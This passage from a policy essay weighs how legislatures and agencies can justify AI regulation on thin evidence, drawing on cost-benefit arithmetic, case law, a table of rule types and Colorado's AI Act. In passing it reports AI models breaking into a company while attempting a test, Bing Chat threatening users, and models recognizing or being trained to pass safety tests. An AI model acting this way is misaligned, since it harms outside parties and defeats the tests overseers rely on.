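Politicians argue about p far more than about r, although r is at least as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much a published safety protocol lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A protocol may not lower it at all if developers already do what the rule requires, or if attackers can use a model that the law doesn't reach. If a rule raises the risk by driving work to less careful developers, r is negative and no value of p can justify the rule. The dollar value of a life matters much less. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, tells its analysts to test their results with values from $7.9 million to $18.5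 million. If the $1 billion rule removes 10 percent of the risk, that range moves its break-even p only between 1 in 790 and 1 in 1,850.

C is easy to understate because it includes the benefits that people give up as well as the salaries of compliance staff. If a rule delays a model that would have helped find a drug, C includes the deaths of patients waiting for that drug.

A million deaths is also far above the frontier laws' threshold of 50 deaths, which comes to $710 million at the official value. Even if a disaster of that size were certain every year, a rule that cut the chance by 10 percent would prevent an expected loss of only $71 million a year. Supporters of a law that costs more than that need to believe that much larger disasters are possible, and the evidence is weakest for those.

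The method fails when people can't estimate p even roughly. If informed estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, people will disagree about whether p exceeds a break-even probability of 1 in 1,420, and the method can't determine who is right.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle would act without an estimate of p. In the weak version, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the strong version, anyone whose activity creates a possible risk has to prove that the activity is safe, and governments must regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

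The principle is most persuasive when proof would come too late to be useful. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply it to human extinction caused by AI. They argue that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it is above zero, and that nobody could learn from the mistake afterward. They conclude that international law already obliges countries to regulate the risk as part of their duty to protect life.

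The weak principle is not enough to support the argument. Under it, a government cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it still needs a good reason to adopt a particular rule. A probability of disaster above zero is not much of a reason, because almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle, which tells governments to act, "leads in no direction at all." Regulation creates risks too, so a government that had to prevent every possible harm could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating. For example, banning the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found flaws in every major operating system, would keep it from criminals, but also from hospitals that could use it to find flaws in their own software. A strict believer in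 precaution would have to oppose both the release and the ban. People who think the principle gives them a clear answer have usually considered only one of the two risks.

Sunstein aimed this objection at the strong version. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he distinguishes it from the weak one, which applies only to serious or irreversible damage. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he also proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators would find the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. In symbols, if u(a, s) is how well things go when the government takes action a and the world turns out to be in state s, maximin selects the action with the highest value of

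min over s of u(a, s)

Sunstein still wanted regulators to consider costs and to check that the precaution did not create a catastrophic risk of its own. Both conditions are necessary because, under maximin, only the worst outcome counts. Someone who followed it mechanically would pay $100 billion as readily as $1 billion for the same small improvement in that outcome.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, suggested in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about what they would gain above the guaranteed minimum. The last condition is doubtful for AI, because few people would give up faster medical research for a small gain in safety. But the condition is much easier to meet when a rule requires them to give up very little.

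The worst outcome of regulating can also be as bad as the worst outcome of not regulating. Many opponents of restricting AI fear that doing so would let a hostile government build the most powerful systems first. If that is possible, either choice could end in catastrophe, and a legislature would again have to ask which choice is more likely to.

### Fat-tailed losses

Disasters vary in size, but break-even calculations usually assume a single size. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when the largest disasters are not rare enough.

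Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster 20 times less likely. The expected number of deaths a year is 10 from disasters of the first size, 5 from those that kill 10,000, 2.5 from those that kill 100,000, and so on. However many sizes we add, the total never exceeds 20. Now suppose that each tenfold increase makes a disaster only 5 times less likely. The expected deaths are then 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, and the total has no limit. A distribution of losses has a fat tail when the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size increases. In the second case, the tail is so fat that the rarest disasters contribute most to the expected deaths.

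Weitzman's result holds even though people can't lose more than they have, because he measured the harm to their welfare rather than their losses in dollars. He assumed that the value of an extra dollar to people rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. He also showed that when we have only limited data about how variable the future is, we should use a probability distribution with a fat tail. If c is future consumption relative to today's and η measures how much people dislike risk, the value of protecting one more dollar for the future is proportional to the average of c^(−η). Under Weitzman's assumptions this average is infinite, so society should pay almost any amount for protection. To get a finite answer, he had to cap how bad a catastrophe could be, and the answer then depended heavily on the cap.

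William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if the tail is very fat and people would pay without limit to avoid ruin. He pointed out that such people would spend nearly everything they had to prevent a minuscule chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid, and nobody does this. He also argued that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens. This last argument is weaker for AI than for the climate, since companies can train a much more capable model within months.

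The same dispute arises in models of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. In this model, whether society should use AI depends mainly on how risk-averse people are and whether there is a limit to how much welfare they can get from consumption.

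Nordhaus is right that placing an infinite value on reducing risk is useless for policy. It would justify two contradictory rules at any price, as long as each had some chance of helping. Weitzman was also right to warn against basing the calculation on a single typical disaster. Nobody knows how fat the tail of AI harms is, and a few small incidents can't show whether a disaster ten times larger is 5 or 20 times less likely. A rule that prevents only small incidents could therefore fail to prevent most of the expected harm.

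### The Pascal's wager objection

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics of AI regulation often say that arguments based on extinction risk have the same form. If L is large enough, pL exceeds C for any p above zero, so the evidence no longer matters.

The break-even formula shows why they worry. If we value each of about eight billion people at the US figure, extinction would cost roughly $114 quadrillion. A rule that cost $100 billion a year and removed 10 percent of the risk would then break even if the risk of extinction were about 1 in 114,000 a year. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. By this arithmetic, even the superforecasters, the more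 sceptical of the two groups, would have to support the rule. Counting future generations as well would justify almost any rule.

A familiar reply to Pascal's wager is that a different god might punish belief. Similarly, one can nearly always imagine a catastrophe that a rule would cause instead of prevent. Without some evidence that one catastrophe is more likely than the other, the two enormous expected harms cancel out and the argument gives no reason to act.

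However, a low probability alone does not make a disaster a Pascalian wager. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that have well under a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, because they have evidence that houses burn down. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a cutoff, say one in a million, but the result then depends on how someone describes the risk. A danger of one in 100,000 exceeds that cutoff as a single risk, but if an analyst divided it evenly among twenty companies, each company's share would fall below the cutoff.

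A better question is what evidence supports the probability. The objection is strong against a costly law justified only by the value of preventing extinction, because only theoretical arguments and forecasts support the probability of extinction. It is weak against a modest law on cyberattacks, because AI systems have already broken into real companies and the feared losses are large but not astronomical.

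### Waiting and irreversible harm

The methods above all assume that a government must decide once, but governments can also wait and learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision can't be undone. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a new kind of AI system would produce $100 billion in benefits a year until a fixed date ten years from now, but has a 5 percent chance of causing the $14.2 trillion disaster. The benefits add up to $1 trillion and the expected loss is $710 billion, so releasing the system immediately is worth $290 billion and passes a cost-benefit test. But if a year of study would show for certain whether the system was dangerous, society could wait, lose one year of benefits and release it only if it was safe. Waiting is worth 95 percent of $900 billion, or $855 billion.

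All the value of waiting comes from what people learn. If they learned nothing from the year of study, they would lose $100 billion and face the same danger afterward, so the release would be worth only $190 billion. In this example, waiting is better if there is at least a 15 percent chance that the study will settle the question. A pause without research is therefore hard to defend on these grounds.

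Opponents of regulation can use the same argument, because laws are hard to repeal once companies and agencies have organized themselves around them. *Radical Optionality* describes the dilemma that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early and be unable to do much if it acts too late. The essay recommends that the government start now to build its capacity to respond, whatever one thinks of the risk. The decision should depend on which mistake would be harder to correct. A legislature can amend a reporting duty next year, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). However, if regulation delays a treatment, the deaths of patients who needed it sooner are also irreversible.

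Acemoglu and Lensman built the best-known economic model of this choice. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Society doesn't know whether there will be a disaster, but becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, then μ changes at the rate

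−λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should adopt the new technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds μλη times the loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, where η is the probability of being stuck. At first μ is high and the gain is small, so few or no sectors should adopt. As μ falls and the technology improves, adoption speeds up.

In their main example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

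Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth comes with greater potential damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. The result holds only when the damage would be large. In sectors where it would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

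Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if the government set each sector's tax equal to the expected damage its companies would not bear. A uniform tax could slow adoption, but it could not stop the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology first if their own losses would be small. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more, and let the other sectors choose freely.

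The model is more useful for its logic than for its numbers. Its 20 percent starting probability is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and it has the same weaknesses as such forecasts. The long delays also depend on assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old. With 2.6 percent growth, the adoption condition implies that no sector should use the new technology for about the first 18 years, partly because there is so little to gain. More than a billion people already use AI, so an initial period without any use is no longer possible.

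The most questionable assumption is that society learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans reached the opposite policy conclusion by assuming that people learn from adoption itself, which generally favors adopting faster. Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Researchers learned a good deal about Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any general release, but OpenAI didn't learn that its models could break into Hugging Face until they had done so. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

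### What legislatures have to prove

A law can be valid without passing any of these tests. In *FCC v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data."

The case concerned a federal cable television law. Under it, a company that served several buildings from one satellite dish needed a local franchise if the buildings had different owners, but not if they had the same owner and the cables stayed off public land. A lower court asked the government to justify the difference, and the Federal Communications Commission could not think of a good reason beyond one a judge had already suggested. The US Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. It reasoned, for example, that Congress might have thought a single landlord could bargain with the cable company on behalf of all the tenants.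 It did not matter whether Congress had thought so or whether it was true. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but complained that such a test was "tantamount to no review at all."

The same standard applies to state laws under the Fourteenth Amendment, so it favors neither level of government. Under this standard, a court is very unlikely to strike down a frontier AI law merely because the evidence of catastrophe is thin. When Zoe Lofgren complained about the evidence for SB 1047, she was disputing whether legislators should pass the bill, not whether they had the power to. Laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech face a stricter standard, which could matter for rules on what developers must publish. States also face some constitutional limits that Congress does not.

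### What agencies have to prove

Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which has only the powers a statute gives it. Two cases about chemicals show how much the statute's wording can matter.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court considered an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that lowered the US limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia in people who breathe a lot of it. Some of the evidence came from Turkish shoemakers who worked in air with 150 to 650 parts per million. OSHA had no good data on the risk at 10 parts per million, but it lowered the limit because its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise.

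The Court rejected the rule in 1980. The statute authorized standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens, in the lead opinion, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers with a "significant risk" of harm. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. He added that OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and did not have to wait for deaths before acting. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, to find out whether the limit was too high.

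Four years earlier, an agency had won with similarly incomplete evidence. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a rule that reduced the lead in gasoline in stages. Everyone agreed that a lot of lead is poisonous, but people also absorb it from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from car exhaust. The manufacturers argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm.

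The court disagreed by five votes to four because the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. It also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. This is close to multiplying p by L. The court read another section of the act, which covered pollutants that have "an adverse effect," as requiring actual harm.

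The two decisions are less opposed than they may look, because the EPA had found a significant risk and explained its evidence, while OSHA had relied on a general assumption to avoid making such a finding. But the Benzene test could fit AI poorly, because Stevens's examples concern one person's chance of dying. If a disaster that would kill a million Americans has a 1 in 1,420 chance of happening each year, each American's annual risk of dying in it is about 1 in 480,000. In the Benzene case, industry witnesses had estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker. A court that looked only at individual odds could consider the AI risk smaller, even though a million people might die at once.

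The justices also disagreed about costs. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA had to show that a rule's costs were reasonable in relation to its benefits. The next year the Court rejected that view in a case about cotton dust (US Supreme Court, *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards that did not consider*). Congress had told OSHA to protect workers as far as was "feasible," and the Court concluded that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits. An AI statute that used the word "feasible" could therefore lead to much more expensive rules than one that told an agency to balance costs and benefits.

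Precise wording matters even more now than when the court in *Ethyl* gave the EPA's reading of the statute "great deference." Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Stevens had made a similar point in 1980, when he refused to assume without a "clear mandate" that Congress had given OSHA such power over American industry. State courts apply their own rules to state agencies, but they too must start from the words of the statute.

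If Congress let a federal office restrict AI models that "have an adverse effect" on public safety, then after *Ethyl* a court might well make the office wait until a model had hurt someone. If the statute required a "significant risk," the office could probably act on cyberattacks, for which it has evidence from incidents and tests, but would struggle to act on biological weapons, for which the public evidence is thin. If the statute covered models that "may endanger" the public and told the office to consider how severe the harm would be, the office could act on weaker evidence. Congress could go further and make developers prove that their models are safe, as it has done for some toxic substances. Developers would then lose whenever the evidence was too thin to decide, which at present is nearly always the case for the risk of an AI system that nobody can stop.

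## Choosing a rule that fits thin evidence

When a legislature decides that some rule is justified despite thin evidence, the best choice depends largely on how much each rule would burden people if the danger turned out to be unreal, and how much people would learn from it in the meantime.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares process rules to nutrition labels, which don't change the food, and substantive rules to ingredient bans, which do.

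The table ranks eight kinds of AI rule by how much evidence they need, from least to most. The order is approximate, since a poorly designed disclosure law can cost more than a well-designed testing law.

| Rule | Evidence needed to justify it | Cost if the risk proves unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans | A plausible argument that the harm could happen | Staff time to write and publish documents |
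| Incident reporting | The same, plus some idea of what an incident would look like | Little for companies without incidents, but the government has to run the system |
| Whistleblower protection | A reason to think companies might hide problems | Some employment disputes and leaked trade secrets |
| Independent audit | A standard that auditors can check against | Fees and staff time every year |
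| Liability and insurance | Little for liability, but a rough estimate of losses for compulsory insurance | Legal fees, premiums and some abandoned products |
| Mandatory testing | Tests that measure the dangerous ability | The price of the tests and a delay to each release |
| Licensing | Tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones | Long delays, lost products and fewer competitors |
| Power to halt | Strong evidence about one model when an official gives the order | Little until someone uses it, then up to the full value of the model |

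### How the rules work and how they fail

Under a disclosure rule, a developer publishes its plan for finding and controlling dangerous abilities in its models. Outsiders can then compare companies and check whether each one follows its own plan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers, whose transparency scores averaged 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for what happens after release. The rule fails when a plan is vague, because a company can easily follow a plan that promises little. A developer also can't disclose what it doesn't know. For example, Anthropic could not have disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filtering before noticing it.

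Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an agency about harms and near misses, and users may report them too. The agency can then learn about dangers that nobody thought to list in the law and connect reports from different companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not where it came from. Incidents often go unreported even when reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. If the definition of an incident is too broad, important reports get lost among trivial ones. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it later.

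Whistleblower protection forbids companies to punish employees who report a danger. It can bring out information that a company would not publish, but only if somebody notices the problem and is willing to risk their career. Many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking, so an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy may have no protection, because the release may be legal. Contractors also often lack protection.

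In an independent audit, outsiders check the developer's claims. This helps only if the auditors are free to report what they find and have a standard to judge it by. METR was not fully free to report its findings in its first review of Anthropic's risk report. Auditors paid by the developer also have a reason to be lenient. Researchers who work without being hired can help, but many developers' terms of service forbid the probing they would need to do. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a legal safe harbor for such work.

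Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. A legislature can adopt liability with little evidence about the probability of a disaster, because a developer that causes no disaster pays no damages for one. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, but the documents arrive after the harm. And no court can collect more than a company has. A company worth $50 billion that caused the $14.2 trillion disaster in the earlier example could pay for less than half a percent of it, and the rest of the loss would give it no reason to be careful.

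Compulsory insurance could partly correct this, since an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for carelessness. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company that did not fund the research, recommends requiring insurance only for a few major developers, and only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would provide the coverage. It would still have to price a risk whose probability nobody knows.

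A mandatory testing law specifies what developers must measure before release, which makes results comparable between companies. It is a process rule if developers only have to run the test and publish the result, and a substantive rule if a bad result blocks the release. The quality of the test matters much more under a substantive rule. Even a good test can mislead if the model recognizes it or the company has trained the model to pass.

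Licensing reverses the usual presumption by requiring permission to release a model, or perhaps even to train one. Applicants have to supply the evidence, so the government learns a great deal. But an agency without a good test can only approve nearly everything or refuse nearly everything. Officials also tend to get more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product, which inclines them to refuse.

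A power to halt lets an official order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it. The FAA used a similar power in 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A legislature can create this power on thin evidence if it requires strong evidence for each order. An order can't retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and an official could abuse the power to punish a company over an unrelated dispute. The power also depends on less burdensome rules, such as incident reporting, because an official who never hears about an incident has no reason to act.

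### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In late 2024, opponents of SB 1047 and several prominent researchers began to call for "evidence-based AI policy," but the two groups were demanding different things.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a stricter demand in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argues that existing laws already apply to every computer system, and that governments should add to them only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning a new class of risk that older technology did not create. Internet worms were such a risk in their day. Casado thinks most fears about AI do not involve a new class of risk, and recalls that people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although companies had since released far more powerful models with little effect on security. He had been a leading opponent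 of SB 1047 and admitted to Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias."

When Casado wrote this, he could fairly say that the debate about marginal risk consisted mostly of "research questions and hypotheticals." That is no longer true of cyberattacks. An AI agent that breaks into a company while trying to pass a test is at least as new a threat as a worm was in 1988. His argument still has force for biological weapons. The GPT-2 example is weak because one false alarm about a limited model is little evidence about models that can exploit every major operating system.

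Casado cited "top AI academics" in support of his position, but these academics asked for less than he did. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published five days before Newsom's veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy," the evidence of risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard." They did not define "highly committal." They favored more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and possibly a registry of capable models, but were vague about how much of this the law should require. A legislator who followed them could vote for a disclosure law that fails Casado's test.

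Casper and colleagues object that the evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for it will overlook some dangers. Developers know most about their own systems and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but the model may also associate certain groups with worse jobs or traits, which is difficult to detect. A record of success can also mislead people about the risk of an accident. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

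They also point to financial ties, citing a study in which most of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for or accepted funding from large technology companies. Five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had business ties that it did not mention. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name any.

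The researchers should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't make their argument wrong. The skew also doesn't always hide danger, because a company that reports alarming abilities in its model can look both responsible and technically impressive. Casper and colleagues print a sentence from Lofgren's 2024 letter beside statements by people who had opposed action on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. This is their least convincing point, because honest and dishonest people often ask for evidence in the same words.

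Their main argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They write that ignorance can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone a substantive rule. They list fifteen process measures, such as registering models, reporting on risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. In February 2025, they found that the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute.

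It would be circular to refuse a reporting rule for lack of evidence that only the reports could supply. But this argument supports a process rule only if the rule would produce evidence about the danger in dispute. Labeling AI-generated content, one of the fifteen measures, would produce no evidence about biological weapons.

### Whether process rules are cheap

Casper and colleagues also claim that process rules usually cost little. They argue that if a computing threshold is badly chosen, some companies will fill in unnecessary paperwork, a cost that is "practically negligible" beside the societal risks of AI. But as the break-even arithmetic showed, a legislator should compare the cost of the paperwork with only the part of the risk that it removes, which could be zero.

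They offer no figures for the cost, but they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices on the list. If the companies keep those commitments, a law would add little to their costs and change little. It would matter when a company would otherwise break its promise, for instance because a competitor is about to release a better model.

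The total cost of a law depends heavily on how many companies it covers. Suppose a yearly risk assessment costs $500,000. If the law applies to ten frontier developers, they will spend $5 million a year in total. If it applies to 20,000 businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans, they will spend $10 billion. Governments also pay. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues write that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents is estimated to cost CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

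Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a jury may later see what they wrote. Casper and colleagues conclude that the law must require such documents, and would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The requirement would stop a company from keeping silent, but its lawyers would still have a strong reason to make the documents as bland as possible.

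Some companies fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This seems a good answer, at least for people who have asked for more evidence.

Their claim is probably right about disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection for a few frontier developers. It is doubtful for yearly audits and wrong for detailed duties on every business that uses AI.

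### The California Report

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to advise the state. Their work led to the California Report of June 2025. Li, co-lead writer Rishi Bommasani and several of the report's senior advisers had signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, but they now put more weight on the danger of waiting.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. But they accept that the evidence for some AI risks is incomplete, so they would begin with rules that generate more evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify." Developers would publish information about their safety practices, the law would protect whistleblowers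 and outside researchers who test that information, and the government would collect reports of incidents.

They answer the worry about the burden of disclosure with an argument from economics. Normally, a company that discloses more has to give up some secrecy or security. But they argue that AI developers disclose so little that the developers could reveal much more while losing almost none of either. Competitors already know some of the information, and a company can describe a general risk without publishing instructions for exploiting it. This is plausible for safety plans but less so for detailed test results on weapons, which may help an attacker.

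The report tried to satisfy both camps, and California passed SB 53 three months later. But it did not resolve two objections to the draft. Some commenters complained that the draft did not define an incident precisely, and others doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI. The report also did not specify what evidence would justify going beyond transparency to mandatory testing or licensing. A legislature that adopts only the first few rules in the table needs a way to decide when they are no longer enough.

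### The costs of acting too early

The threshold of 10^26 operations shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate computing use before training starts, when there is no model to test. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and Bommasani, Arora and colleagues found "no solid evidence" behind the numbers governments had chosen. The European Union applies its strictest duties at 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold.

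A fixed computing threshold can miss capable models and cover unremarkable ones. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26, and the law would no longer apply. Developers can also improve a small model's performance by letting it compute longer when it answers or by training it on a larger model's outputs. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a hundredth of the threshold will cross it in less than three and a half years, when its model may be unremarkable.

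When a harmless model crosses the threshold, the consequences depend on the rule. A disclosure law would require some paperwork from its developer, but a licensing law could keep the model off the market. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend using the amount of computing only as a first filter, and letting regulators change both the threshold and what it measures. The European Union does this. Its regulator can also consider a model's test results and number of users, and a scientific panel can flag dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

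A company can also comply with a rule without making anything safer. It may hire people to produce documents rather than fix problems, and the documents may make the public trust it more. Companies may not even produce documents if they can decide whether the rule covers them, as they could under one New York law on AI. Few businesses visibly complied with that law, and outsiders could not tell which of the others were exempt and which were breaking it.

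Rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. Audits have a fixed cost, so a $5 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion and half of revenue at one with $10 million. In a podcast from a16z, Casado's firm, the speakers argue that uncertainty about rules on development already discourages open releases and pushes young researchers toward Chinese open models. The firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in this argument, but fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. The fixed-cost problem applies less to the frontier laws, because a company that can afford 10^26 operations is not a small business.

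Finally, a premature rule can be hard to repeal, but the effects of early inaction can last just as long. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's worm infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained long afterward because so much already depended on the original design. Waiting can't limit lasting effects like these, but a legislature that acts early can reduce the risk of being stuck with a premature rule by making its rules easy to amend.

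### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law and then retreated from it. The law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law and aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It required developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess their systems' effects, manage the risks and make disclosures, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

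When Polis signed the law, he complained that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Legislators could not agree on any, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. The state and xAI then agreed to suspend enforcement, and a judge approved the agreement without deciding whether the law was constitutional, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes.

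On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that had passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the yearly impact assessments. From January 2027, businesses must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavorable, they can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a review by a human with the authority to change it.

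The new law is narrower than the old one, but it has no exemption for small businesses, as the old one had (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). In October, business groups were asking the attorney general to reconsider his draft rules and complaining about the short time to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

The old law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe, and thin evidence was not its main problem, since researchers had documented biased AI systems well before 2024. The main complaint was the burden, much of which came from process rules. This counts against the assumption that such rules are always cheap. Companies also spent money preparing for the law. Some had built programs around recognized safety standards because the old law would have given them a defense in court, and the new one doesn't, according to Jones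 Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The old law never took effect, so nobody learned whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

xAI argued that the required disclosures about bias violated its freedom of speech, and that argument could also matter for frontier laws. No court has ruled on it, but a frontier law is safer from such a challenge if it requires developers to disclose facts, such as which tests they ran, rather than opinions on a disputed subject.

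Other parts of Colorado's experience don't apply to frontier AI laws. Colorado's law applied to a vast number of ordinary businesses, while a frontier law applies to a few very large developers. Colorado could also replace prevention with correction, because a bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused, but human review can't undo a pandemic.

### Rules that change with the evidence

Legislators can avoid relying entirely on today's evidence by specifying in the law what new evidence would change their response. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a particular AI ability or a demonstrated harm, with responses agreed in advance. A legislator who expects AI to threaten the power grid next year and one who thinks it never will can both vote for a rule that takes effect only if the threat appears, since the sceptic expects the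 rule to impose no burden.

A trigger has to specify who measures what, how much is enough and what follows. It should also specify when the stricter rule ends. Here is one for cyberattacks, in the form of a short statute:

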